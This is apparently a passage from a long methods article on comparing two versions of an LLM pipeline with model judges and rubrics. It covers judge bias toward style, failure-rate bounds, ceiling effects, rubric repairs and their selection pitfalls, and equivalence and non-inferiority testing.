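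4. A judge reads the reasons for the flipped decisions. The study drops a detail if more than 30% of them cite it.

Arcuschin and colleagues detected effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). They had 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each detail. If one decision in 20 flips, detecting an effect of 1.5 points takes about 1,740 pairs, even before any correction for multiple tests. Only 67% of the detected effects had 95% intervals that excluded zero, which is odd for results that had passed a stricter test, so the smallest effects deserve some caution.

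A team can adapt this method to its own pipeline by changing a detail that should not affect the answer and counting how often the answer changes. With 40 items, though, the team would detect only very large effects.

### Whether preferences track accuracy

Judges' preferences can be evidence of correctness even if judges are drawn to style, as Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better*. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, and had 10 to 27 models answer in free text. A model judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer and chose the one it was more confident was right. A Bradley-Terry model turned those choices into a ranking.

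On four of the five benchmarks, the ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order, and the judge itself could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly. When the judge graded each answer separately instead, 38.2% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for length and formatting made little difference to the rankings.

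Older evidence points the other way. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' results on Arena-Hard with their results on two collections of tests with known answers, and found correlations of only 0.40 and 0.51.

Remeli and Hardt used questions with one correct answer and told the judge to look for correctness, while Arena-Hard's prompts are open-ended and its judge gives an overall preference. Feuer and colleagues also compared only top models, and correlations tend to be lower when models are close in ability. Preferences therefore seem reliable as a rough guide to accuracy on factual questions. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this extends to open-ended tasks, where most teams use rubrics.

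Even a nearly perfect ranking of many models is weak evidence that a judge can compare two similar versions of one pipeline. In the new study, the judge ranked 12 models on MMLU-Pro and put four of the 66 pairs in the wrong order. Most pairs are easy to order because the models are far apart. If all four errors were between neighbours in the ranking, the judge got four of the 11 neighbouring pairs wrong, while guessing would get five or six wrong on average.

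The study had also removed models that were within one percentage point of another in accuracy. Putting them back for one benchmark lowered Kendall's tau, a stricter measure of rank agreement, only from 0.85 to 0.82. But this small drop doesn't show that the judge can order such close models correctly, because the 41 models then formed 820 pairs, and few of those pairs were close in accuracy.

Style matters more when two versions are nearly equal because correctness separates them on fewer items. In Remeli and Hardt's data, both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of comparisons. When they added pointless repetition to one answer in such a pair, the judge became much less likely to choose it, but the repetition had no clear effect when only one answer was correct.

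An invented case shows what this can do to a win rate. Suppose only the old version is right on 12% of items, only the new version is right on 10%, and the two are equally correct on the other 78%. The judge always recognises the correct answer when there is only one, but picks the new version's tidier answer 60% of the time when correctness doesn't decide. The new version then wins

0.10 + 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.568

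or about 57% of comparisons, even though it is two points less accurate. The length effect in *JudgmentBench* is a real example of the same problem. To claim better accuracy, the team has to check the answers.

### Trustworthiness as a set of failure rates

Trustworthiness has no single test, but a team can measure several ways in which users' trust would be misplaced:

- the share of answers with a fabricated claim, such as a source that doesn't exist or a figure that the cited source doesn't contain
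- the share of confident answers that are wrong
- the share of answers with an error that could harm someone who acted on it

The team needs to define each failure before grading and have someone check the answers against sources. Counting answers is usually safer than counting claims, because several fabricated claims in one answer often come from the same mistake.

Unjustified confidence can change a great deal while accuracy barely moves. A common measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

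calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. When Cho and Kweon reproduced an earlier mathematics study, choosing the answer that the model considered most probable gave 21.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 73.1 points. A majority vote gave 24.8% accuracy and an error of 13.4 points. Accuracy differed by three points and calibration by 60. (The confidence came from the sampled answers and their probabilities, not from how certain the wording sounded.)

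Measuring calibration error also takes a large sample. In a group of four answers given with 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 16 points between confidence and accuracy. With 40 items, a count of confident wrong answers is easier to interpret.

Users may also care whether a system succeeds every time. Bjarnason and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Two versions can have the same average while one is much more consistent, and detecting that difference requires running each item more than once.

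### What a clean sample proves

A test set with no serious failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
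| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bounds. The bounds are one-sided and apply only to prompts like those in the sample. If the 40 items in the running example contained no fabricated sources, the new version could still fabricate a source in one of every 14 answers.

Showing that a failure rate has fallen takes more items still. Suppose it drops from 4% to 2%. With independent samples for the two versions, the sample-size formula gives

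n = 7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 items per version

Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new version fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, and about 385 prompts are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number. With unrelated failures and only 40 prompts per version, the new version would show at least as many failures as the old one in about 43% of evaluations, even though its true failure rate is half as high.

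Small safety tests can also produce false alarms. Xu and colleagues first used only ten prompts to check whether training had weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests, and found a drop of ten points. The drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repetitions of the test then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

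These calculations assume that the evaluator makes no errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), model judges classified answers as correct or incorrect with an average accuracy of 96.5%. The 3.5% error rate is as large as the failure rates the team wants to compare. Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of errors, and more detailed prompts made judges stricter.

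Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers, which makes it about 97% accurate. If the true failure rate falls from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 6.5% to 4.7%. Because the measured difference is smaller and noisier, the team needs about 2,740 items per version, 2.4 times as many as with a perfect judge. Having a person check every flagged answer removes most of the false alarms. A person should also check a random sample of the unflagged answers, since missed failures would make both versions look safer than they are.

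### A higher mean with more serious failures

A mean gives the same weight to four small improvements as to one answer that falls from 5 to 1. Suppose a new version raises 12% of answers from 4 to 5 and turns 1% of answers from a 5 into a 1 because they now contain a dangerous error. The mean changes by

0.12 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = +0.08

This is almost the same as the delta of 0.075 in the running example. With 40 items, the team has a 67% chance of seeing none of the new dangerous errors, so it would probably record a small gain and no sign of harm.

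Xu and colleagues found gains and losses occurring together when they trained a model on its own solutions that had reached the correct answer. On 1,163 mathematics problems, the model's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved before. Comparable checks on an unchanged model produced a median of eight such losses, so noise accounts for few of them. The researchers had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller share of losses.

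The team should therefore test average quality and serious failures separately. For average quality, it can use the paired differences in rubric scores. For failures, it needs a yes-or-no measure, a maximum failure rate set before grading, and a sample large enough to test that limit. About 300 items with no failures are enough to support a limit of 1%. With one failure, the team needs about 470 items in total, and it should choose the sample size in advance.

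If the team will release the new version only when both tests succeed, it can run each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, because requiring both makes a mistaken release less likely. It does need a correction if success on either test would be enough to announce an improvement.

The failure test can also use a different set of prompts. If most dangerous errors involve medication doses, a set of dosing questions will expose more of them per item than a sample of everyday requests. The team can use this set to find out which version fails more often on risky prompts, but the failure rate will be higher than the one users experience. To estimate the rate for users, the team still needs to test a random sample of ordinary prompts or weight each type of prompt by how often users send it.

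## Changing the rubric and the items so that gains can show

The team in the running example would need about 386 items to detect a gain of 0.075 with its current rubric. Changing the evaluation to get more information from each item may take less work. The repairs below start with the one that takes the least work, which leaves the rubric and items unchanged, and end with writing new items. After any of them, the team has to grade both versions' answers again.

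### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A language model that grades an answer computes a probability for every possible score and normally reports the most likely one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead averaged all the scores, weighting each by its probability. In their example, two short stories have the same most likely score, 5, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31.

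They tested four judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, without writing out its reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie earned half credit. The averages picked the better answer on 72% of those tied pairs. Breaking the ties therefore added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points.

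This repair requires a judge whose provider reveals the probabilities, and not all providers do. It is also much less useful when the judge reasons in writing first, because most of the probability then usually falls on one score. Written reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Averaging also can't separate two answers if the judge puts all the probability on a 5 for both.

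Lengthening the scale is a poor way to reveal gains. When Wang, Zhang and Choi went from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings of the same 150 items by 12 graduate students and six models on three scales. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. But on MT-Bench's conversations the 0–10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be chance. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study varies the range of the scale but doesn't isolate the effect of adding levels. It gives a team no reason to expect a 0–100 scale to reveal a hidden gain.

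### Describing the top level so that few answers reach it

Many rubrics define a 5 with a phrase such as "accurate and helpful", which most answers from a strong model satisfy. A stricter definition might require the answer to state the main exception, give a source for every figure and need no editing before use.

Suppose the new descriptions move all four cut-points in the worked model up by one standard deviation of quality. The share of old answers scoring 5 falls from 68% to 29%, and the expected delta rises from 0.08 to 0.13. But the scores also vary more, so if the two versions' scores are independent, the number of items needed falls by only a little over a quarter.

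The calculation assumes that the judge will apply the new descriptions, but it may not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. The model judge reversed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Following a reversed criterion can mean rewarding something plainly bad, so judges may be less likely to follow one than to apply a stricter top level. Still, the team should regrade some old answers with the new descriptions and check that the share of fives falls.

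Adding more detail throughout the rubric can make grading worse. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite rubrics to include evaluator roles, explicit rules and examples of difficult cases. They measured error as the average distance from expert grades, expressed as a fraction of the scale. GPT-4.1's error on student essays hardly changed (0.134 before, 0.131 after), but its error on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.436. Rewriting only the one description that too many answers meet is safer.

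### Splitting a broad criterion into observable ones

A criterion such as "well supported" can be split into three: every figure has a source, the source contains the figure, and the answer points out any weak evidence. This leaves the judge less to interpret. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric around things a judge could count, which reduced the spread between strong judges' scores by 85%. A weak judge's scores barely changed. But closer agreement doesn't give scores more room to rise, since the judges may agree that every answer meets all the new criteria.

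RAND's report argues against splitting up the grading. Dev and colleagues compared applying a single rubric in one request with two ways of dividing the grading. For essays and harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a small tree of weighted sub-criteria. For two biology tasks, the judge checked the items on a list one at a time and added up the results. The table shows the errors of a larger and a smaller judge.

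| Task | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The single rubric had the lower error in seven of these eight comparisons. The exception was a smaller model working through lists of up to 22 items. This fits a wider pattern, since all three smaller judges did better on the biology questions with the list. The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric with weaker baseline judges, not with the split rubrics.

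These results are good evidence against having a model split a rubric automatically, but weaker evidence against splitting rubrics in general. A model wrote the sub-criteria, and the researchers fitted the weights to 85 synthetic answers. A sum of sub-scores may also be a poor match for both tasks, because the experts had given each essay one overall grade, and whether a model complied with a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no question. The error measure also penalises a judge for being uniformly strict, although uniform strictness cancels out when one version's score is subtracted from the other's.

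*Autorubric* recommends the opposite, a separate request for each criterion, so that an impression of one quality doesn't affect the score for another. In its test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, a weakness that a single overall score would hide. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, and 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria, where it was usually within one level. This doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable, because two options are easier to match than several and the test had only one yes-or-no criterion.

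Separate criteria don't always need separate requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three judges the same criteria either one at a time or as a whole rubric. They compared the two methods for each judge on nine sets of human-graded material, making 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in four comparisons and was within five points in 16, while the other seven were inconclusive. Only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were gains of about six points with the whole rubric, on essays by language learners. The judges also graded these essays less harshly with the whole rubric, so part of the gain may only be a shift in strictness.

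Grading one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as grading all the criteria together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Switching between the two methods changed 12–24% of individual verdicts, while repeating the same requests changed 7–14%. A team can therefore choose mainly on cost, provided it grades both versions of the system the same way.

Splitting a criterion makes most sense when an expert can name parts that are identifiable in the text and matter separately to users. A quality such as persuasiveness is better scored as a whole because it depends on how the parts work together. A weak judge with a long checklist may need to score one item at a time, and the team should test on its own material whether this helps.

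### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

If both versions get full marks on three of four criteria, deleting those three makes both the average delta and its standard error four times as large, so the p-value stays the same. The test becomes more sensitive only if the team adds a criterion on which the answers differ.

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, look for such criteria by comparing several attempts at the same task. In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt writes formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when the data change, so the rubric needs a criterion that checks for this. They treat a criterion that every attempt meets as a warning sign but not proof of a fault, because it may be an essential safety requirement that every answer should meet.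 A team can keep such requirements as separate pass-or-fail checks and leave them out of the average.

On a public spreadsheet benchmark, their rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model had written from the task and the original workbook alone. Comparing attempts probably doesn't explain that advantage, because their system also had information from the correct workbook, and they had used only one attempt per task to repair these rubrics. When they used attempts from three models, reviewing agents judged 11 of 19 repairs to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. One kind of harmful repair accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

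A difference between answers may not matter to anyone, so the team should test each proposed criterion. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) does this by editing answers to meet or violate it. In one case, the question was which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion required two separate reasoning steps. Editing a good answer to violate the criterion removed its whole justification and made it worse. But another answer already justified the choice in one step, and splitting that step in two didn't improve it. The method therefore rejected the criterion, which the first edit alone would have wrongly supported.

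### Giving the judge a reference answer

Reference answers take more work because someone with the right knowledge has to write or check one for every item. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* provides the most direct evidence of their effect. Four small open models graded a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,500 questions. Showing the models a reference answer widened the gap between the average scores for correct and incorrect answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale. It also raised the share of correct answers that scored 4 or 5 from 73.3% to 97.5%.

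The benefit for ordinary answers is probably smaller. The correct answer the judges graded was identical to the reference they were shown, so they only had to notice the match. The rubric also changed, from truthfulness to consistency with the reference.

Giving the judge a reference answer can also make a ceiling effect worse. With the reference, the correct answers averaged 4.90, only 0.10 points below the maximum. A reference helps when the judge is missing errors. But if the pipeline's answers are already correct and differ in judgement or usefulness, a reference may push even more of them to the maximum.

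References can also be wrong. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' audit of 19 repairs, the benchmark's reference was wrong in 11. The audit covered tasks on which several models' attempts had led to a repair, so the error rate across all tasks is probably lower. For open-ended questions, a list of facts that a good answer must contain is often safer than a model answer, because it doesn't penalise different wording or structure.

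### Writing harder items

New items take more work than any other repair, because the team has to write them, run both versions on them and often prepare new references. They are also the only repair that helps if the pipeline has really solved the current tasks. In the worked model, items that lower both versions' quality by one standard deviation have the same effect as raising the cut-points by that amount.

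The team should first check its existing items. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that leading models solve almost perfectly, and people inspected the results. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading problems. On such a set, the last few lost points may come from faulty items, and harder questions with the same grading faults would only add noise.

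The team should make items harder by using features it can specify before running either version, such as longer documents, conflicting sources or several requirements at once. If the items are too hard, both versions fail and the scores bunch at the bottom. The team should also keep a set of ordinary prompts and report the results separately, since the harder items don't represent what users typically ask.

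### Checking the revised rubric with planted defects

A rubric that spreads the scores out may be separating good answers from bad ones, or long answers from short ones. To find out, the team can take answers that experts consider sound and change each one in known ways. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to change its verdict after a small edit that alters the quality in question, and to keep its verdict after an edit that doesn't. *MAWILE* (2026) describes several earlier tests of judges built on the same principle.

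*EngTrace* planted one defect in each of 120 sound solutions to engineering problems. Sixty of the defects were a wrong digit in an intermediate value, and the other 60 misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. The judge graded the altered step and the original step separately. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that flagged every step would have caught none.

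To check a graded rubric, the team needs defects of different sizes, and experts should agree on how to rank the defects by size before any grading. The invented results below are averages for 20 answers.

| Form of the answer | Old rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by an expert | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Original | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| One unsupported claim added | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Main exception removed | 4.7 | 3.1 |
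| Conclusion reversed | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Original, reworded to be 30% longer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The old rubric clearly detects only the reversed conclusion. The revised one puts every change in the right order and ignores the extra length. The first row matters most for a ceiling effect, because planted defects test only whether the rubric can score an answer lower than the original. The averages can hide mistakes on individual answers, so the team should also count how many of the 20 sets of scores fall in the right order.

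Under the revised rubric, adding one unsupported claim to every answer lowers the score by about 0.4, which can help the team decide how small a gain would still matter. However, planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

The next check is agreement with experts, who should grade a random sample of real answers without knowing which version wrote them. The experts' agreement with each other is a useful standard. In *NoeVera* (2026), an evaluation of a research system, agreement on one group of tasks was 0.79 between two human graders and 0.78 between the model judges' average and the human average.

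A reliability figure from other kinds of tasks can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that the average of six model judges had a reliability of 0.944 across all their material but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. Judges can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, models that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. In *EngTrace*, leaving out any one of the three judges hardly changed the scores, yet for all but one of the models, each judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it saw. The team therefore needs to check both agreement and planted defects, because neither is enough alone.

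### When a repair favours the new version

The easiest way to make a gain appear is to choose criteria on which the new version happens to score higher. Suppose a team drafts 20 criteria, grades the 40 pairs of answers on all of them and keeps the five with the largest deltas. Even if the versions are equally good, the new rubric will show an average gain of 0.10, assuming the criteria are independent and each delta has a standard error of 0.083. An analyst who didn't know about the selection would calculate a standard error of 0.037 for that gain and a p-value of about .007.

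Removing items can do the same. If the team in the running example looks closely at the four items on which the new version lost a point, it may well find a fault in each. Dropping all four leaves seven rises and no falls, with a delta of 0.19 and a sign-test p-value of .016. Each exclusion could be defensible, but the team would probably have found similar faults in the other 36 items if it had looked as hard.

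*RubricHub* (2026) automates the writing of stricter criteria by showing a model two answers and prompting it to write criteria that the better one should pass and the worse one should fail. This is reasonable when someone already knows which answer is better. If a team used the same prompt on answers from its old and new versions and assumed that the new one was better, the criteria would be written to favor the new version whether or not it was better.

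Huang and colleagues examined 31 additional dimensions for their rubric. The improvements measured on the data used for selection overstated the benefit about eightfold, and on held-out data none of the additions separated the models better than the existing rubric. *Autorubric* reports a training experiment in which the researchers tested ten saved versions of a model on 81 prompts and chose the best. Its gain on those prompts was 0.039. With newly generated answers and a different judge, the gain was 0.023 and no longer significant. Selection and the change of judge may each explain part of the drop.

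Testing on fresh items removes the luck from such a choice, but it doesn't make the rubric fair. If the new version adds a search tool and a criterion rewards searching, the new version will win on any set of items, whether or not its answers are better. *NoeVera*'s audit removed six criteria for this reason, because they rewarded the use of a tool and not the correct use of evidence. The team should therefore revise the rubric without looking at the new version's answers:

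1. The team treats its existing 40 items as a development set and revises the rubric using only the old version's answers, edited copies of them and what users say they need. Answers from other models can add variety.
2. Someone who doesn't know the scores checks every item for faults, and the team applies the same rules for exclusion to all of them.
3. The team runs the planted-defect and expert checks, then freezes the rubric, the judge, the grading prompt, the weights and the planned test.
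4. It draws fresh items from the same source as the prompts it wants to draw conclusions about, runs both versions on them and grades all the answers with the frozen rubric.
5. If the results suggest another change to the rubric, these items become part of the development set, and the next test needs new ones.

It is harder to justify adding a criterion based on judges' reasons for preferring the new version. Those reasons may point to a quality that users value and the rubric lacks, but they come from comparisons that included the new version's answers, so the criterion could favor that version. The team can use them if people who haven't seen the results confirm that the quality matters, and if the team also looks for qualities on which judges preferred the old version. Even then, it is safer to report the new criterion separately from the original total.

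The revised rubric also needs its own sample size calculation, because the paired differences will have a different variance. The team can get a first estimate of that variance by running the old version twice on the development set and grading both sets of answers. The estimate will be somewhat low because it leaves out variation in the true gain across items, so the team should plan for more items than the formula suggests.

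## Wording the conclusion when the difference is near zero

A team that revises its rubric and tests it on fresh items may still get a delta close to zero. Reports usually call this "no significant difference", a phrase that can describe three different findings:

- The data rule out a gain large enough to matter. To claim this, the team needs a smallest worthwhile gain fixed in advance, a confidence interval that ends below it, and evidence that the rubric can register a gain of that size.
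- The data cannot settle the question. The confidence interval includes both zero and gains that would matter.
- The rubric could not have shown the gain. The evidence for this comes from the ceiling checks, for example when answers that experts have improved score no higher than the originals. The interval may be narrow, which makes this finding easy to confuse with a real absence of improvement.

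A finding that the two versions perform about equally is a good reason to drop a new version that was meant to be better, but an inconclusive result is not. Researchers often claim there is no difference without evidence for it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

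### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence for its own assumption that the difference is zero. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and asks whether the data contradict that. Lakens describes the most common version, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before grading, the team sets an equivalence margin Δ, the largest difference it would still consider too small to matter.
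2. It tests whether the delta is significantly above −Δ, using t = (delta + Δ) / SE.
3. It tests whether the delta is significantly below +Δ, using t = (delta − Δ) / SE.
4. If both one-sided p-values are below .05, the team can claim that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Running two one-sided tests gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

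Suppose the team in the running example had set a margin of 0.2. With a delta of 0.075 and a standard error of 0.083, the lower test gives t = 3.31 (p = .001) and the upper test gives t = −1.50 (p = .07). The upper test fails, so the team has not shown equivalence. The 90% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.22 and exceeds the margin only at its upper end. If the margin were 0.15, the team's target gain for planning, the upper test would fail more clearly.

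Even if the versions were exactly equal, a comparison on 40 items would pass this test only about half the time, so failing it isn't evidence that they differ. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 60 items if the versions are equal, or about 110 if the true gain is 0.075, because that gain is closer to the margin.

### Testing that the new version is not much worse

If the new version is cheaper or faster, the team may only need to show that its answers are not much worse. A non-inferiority test does this using only the lower of the two tests. In the running example, with a margin of 0.1 fixed before grading, t = (0.075 + 0.1) / 0.083 = 2.11 and p = .02, so the team can exclude a loss of more than 0.1 points in the mean score.

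Drug regulators use a stricter standard. They check the 95% interval, which halves the error allowed on each side. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does so in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The running example narrowly passes this test too, because its 95% interval starts at −0.09.

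A version can be "non-inferior" and still be worse. One of the FDA's illustrations shows a drug that is measurably worse than the standard treatment but within the margin. Similarly, a delta with an interval from −0.09 to −0.01 would pass a margin of 0.1 even though the scores had fallen. Serious failures still need a separate test.

### How much depends on the margin

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of language models that adjust audio settings on request, claims that two models are equivalent on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which is within the margin of 0.25, but the same data would not have supported the claim with a margin of 0.2. The two versions in the running example would also count as equivalent with a margin of 0.25. However, the old version is only 0.40 below the maximum,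 so using this margin would mean treating more than half of the largest possible gain as unimportant.

The study's justification for its margin is that it is stricter than a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have given 0.44. In the running example, no gain could exceed 0.44, so a team using 0.44 as its margin would be testing only for losses.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is risky for a product decision because a smaller evaluation gets a wider margin. With 40 items, the margin would be about 0.24, and the running example would pass. A team usually has a practical basis for choosing a margin, such as the cost of the new version.

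A difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points between the two languages. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although four had significant differences of up to 4.8 points. The conclusion in such a case should state that a difference exists and is smaller than the margin.

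Many equivalence claims don't state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 claims that a language model still performs as well after compression, and none had declared a margin in advance. In Singh's own comparison of two compression methods on 1,000 mathematics problems, accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the results changed from right to wrong between the two methods and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

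Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems, but this is too few. With that many problems, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, but both have to succeed, which happens only 60% of the time. Lakens's formula accounts for this and gives about 3,780 problems.

### Equal scores and unequal quality

An equivalence test on scores crowded near the maximum can show that the scores are nearly equal, but not that the answers are equally good. In the worked model, improving a strong pipeline by half a standard deviation of quality raises its mean score only from 4.82 to 4.93. With 300 items, the 90% interval for the difference would typically be about 0.06 to 0.16, which is within a margin of 0.2. The versions would pass as equivalent even though an accurate judge would prefer the new one 64% of the time.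 The ceiling can hide a loss of quality in the same way, so a non-inferiority result needs the same caution.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The EMA warns that poor sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent but not of falsely declaring one superior. A team that wants to claim equivalence therefore has a stronger duty to check its rubric than a team that claims a gain.

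Researchers can test a clinical trial's sensitivity by giving a third group a placebo. Similarly, a software team can grade an older, clearly weaker version alongside the other two. This shows only whether the rubric can detect losses in quality, so the team still needs the expert-improved answers to check whether it can detect gains.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) shows that average scores can be nearly equal even when the texts differ visibly. Ten professional translators graded English-to-Korean translations on a 100-point scale, one segment at a time but usually with the whole document in view. Some documents were translated by one system, and others were patchworks of translations from several systems. The single-system documents averaged 86.1 and the patchworks 86.9, which are equivalent within the study's margin of 3 points.

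In a separate test, three readers saw matched passages of both kinds and had to say which read like the work of a single translator. They picked the consistent one in 87.3% of trials, which shows that they could see the inconsistency but not how much they minded it. The scale had more than 13 points of headroom. Kim and colleagues blame the scoring method, which gave the translators nowhere to record a problem that spans several segments. Even a rubric with plenty of headroom can therefore make different versions look equivalent if it lacks the relevant criterion.

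### Two null results reported well

*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) tested whether rewriting an AI assistant's stored notes more explicitly makes different language models interpret them the same way. On 172 synthetic notes, agreement about facts rose from 0.730 to 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference of 0.009 had a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033 (p = .46).

They estimated that their sample could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or larger. They therefore concluded that their data could not distinguish between no effect and one too small to detect. They also suggest that the models may disagree mainly because of how their developers trained them, in which case clearer notes would help little. A second measure, agreement about emotional content, rose by 0.050 (p = .010), but they report that this increase was not significant after correction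 for six tests.

They could have drawn a stronger conclusion if they had declared a margin beforehand. If they had decided that only a gain of at least 0.05 in factual agreement would matter, they could have used the same interval to rule out a meaningful gain.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) declared margins in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They asked five language models to judge applications that differed only in the applicant's name. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models gave Black applicants 0.090 points more in individual ratings and placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran used those two numbers as margins for comparing Black and White applicants in hiring decisions.

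For ratings, the 90% interval reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin (p = .029). For rankings, differences of up to 0.174 positions were still possible after the first sample, so the researchers collected 3,000 more rankings. The interval from the combined data reached 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067 (p = .013). They claim to have ruled out a ranking penalty of the published size only for hiring, because their tests for lending and medical triage were not sensitive enough.

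They also planted known differences in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis could detect them. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but the intervals for planted differences of 0.05 and 0.10 included zero. The check therefore supports the method in general, but not for differences as small as those in dispute. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra hiring rankings after seeing the first result. The margins are based on an earlier study's estimate, which is not necessarily the smallest disparity that would matter to an applicant.

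### Power computed from the observed delta

After a non-significant result, a team may be tempted to calculate the power its test would have had if the observed delta were the true one. In the running example, this "observed power" is about 15%, and the team might offer it as a separate explanation for the flat score. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that it adds no information because the p-value determines it completely. For an ordinary two-sided test with a normal approximation, the conversion is:

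| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| .05 | 50% |
| .10 | 38% |
| .20 | 25% |
| .37 | 15% |

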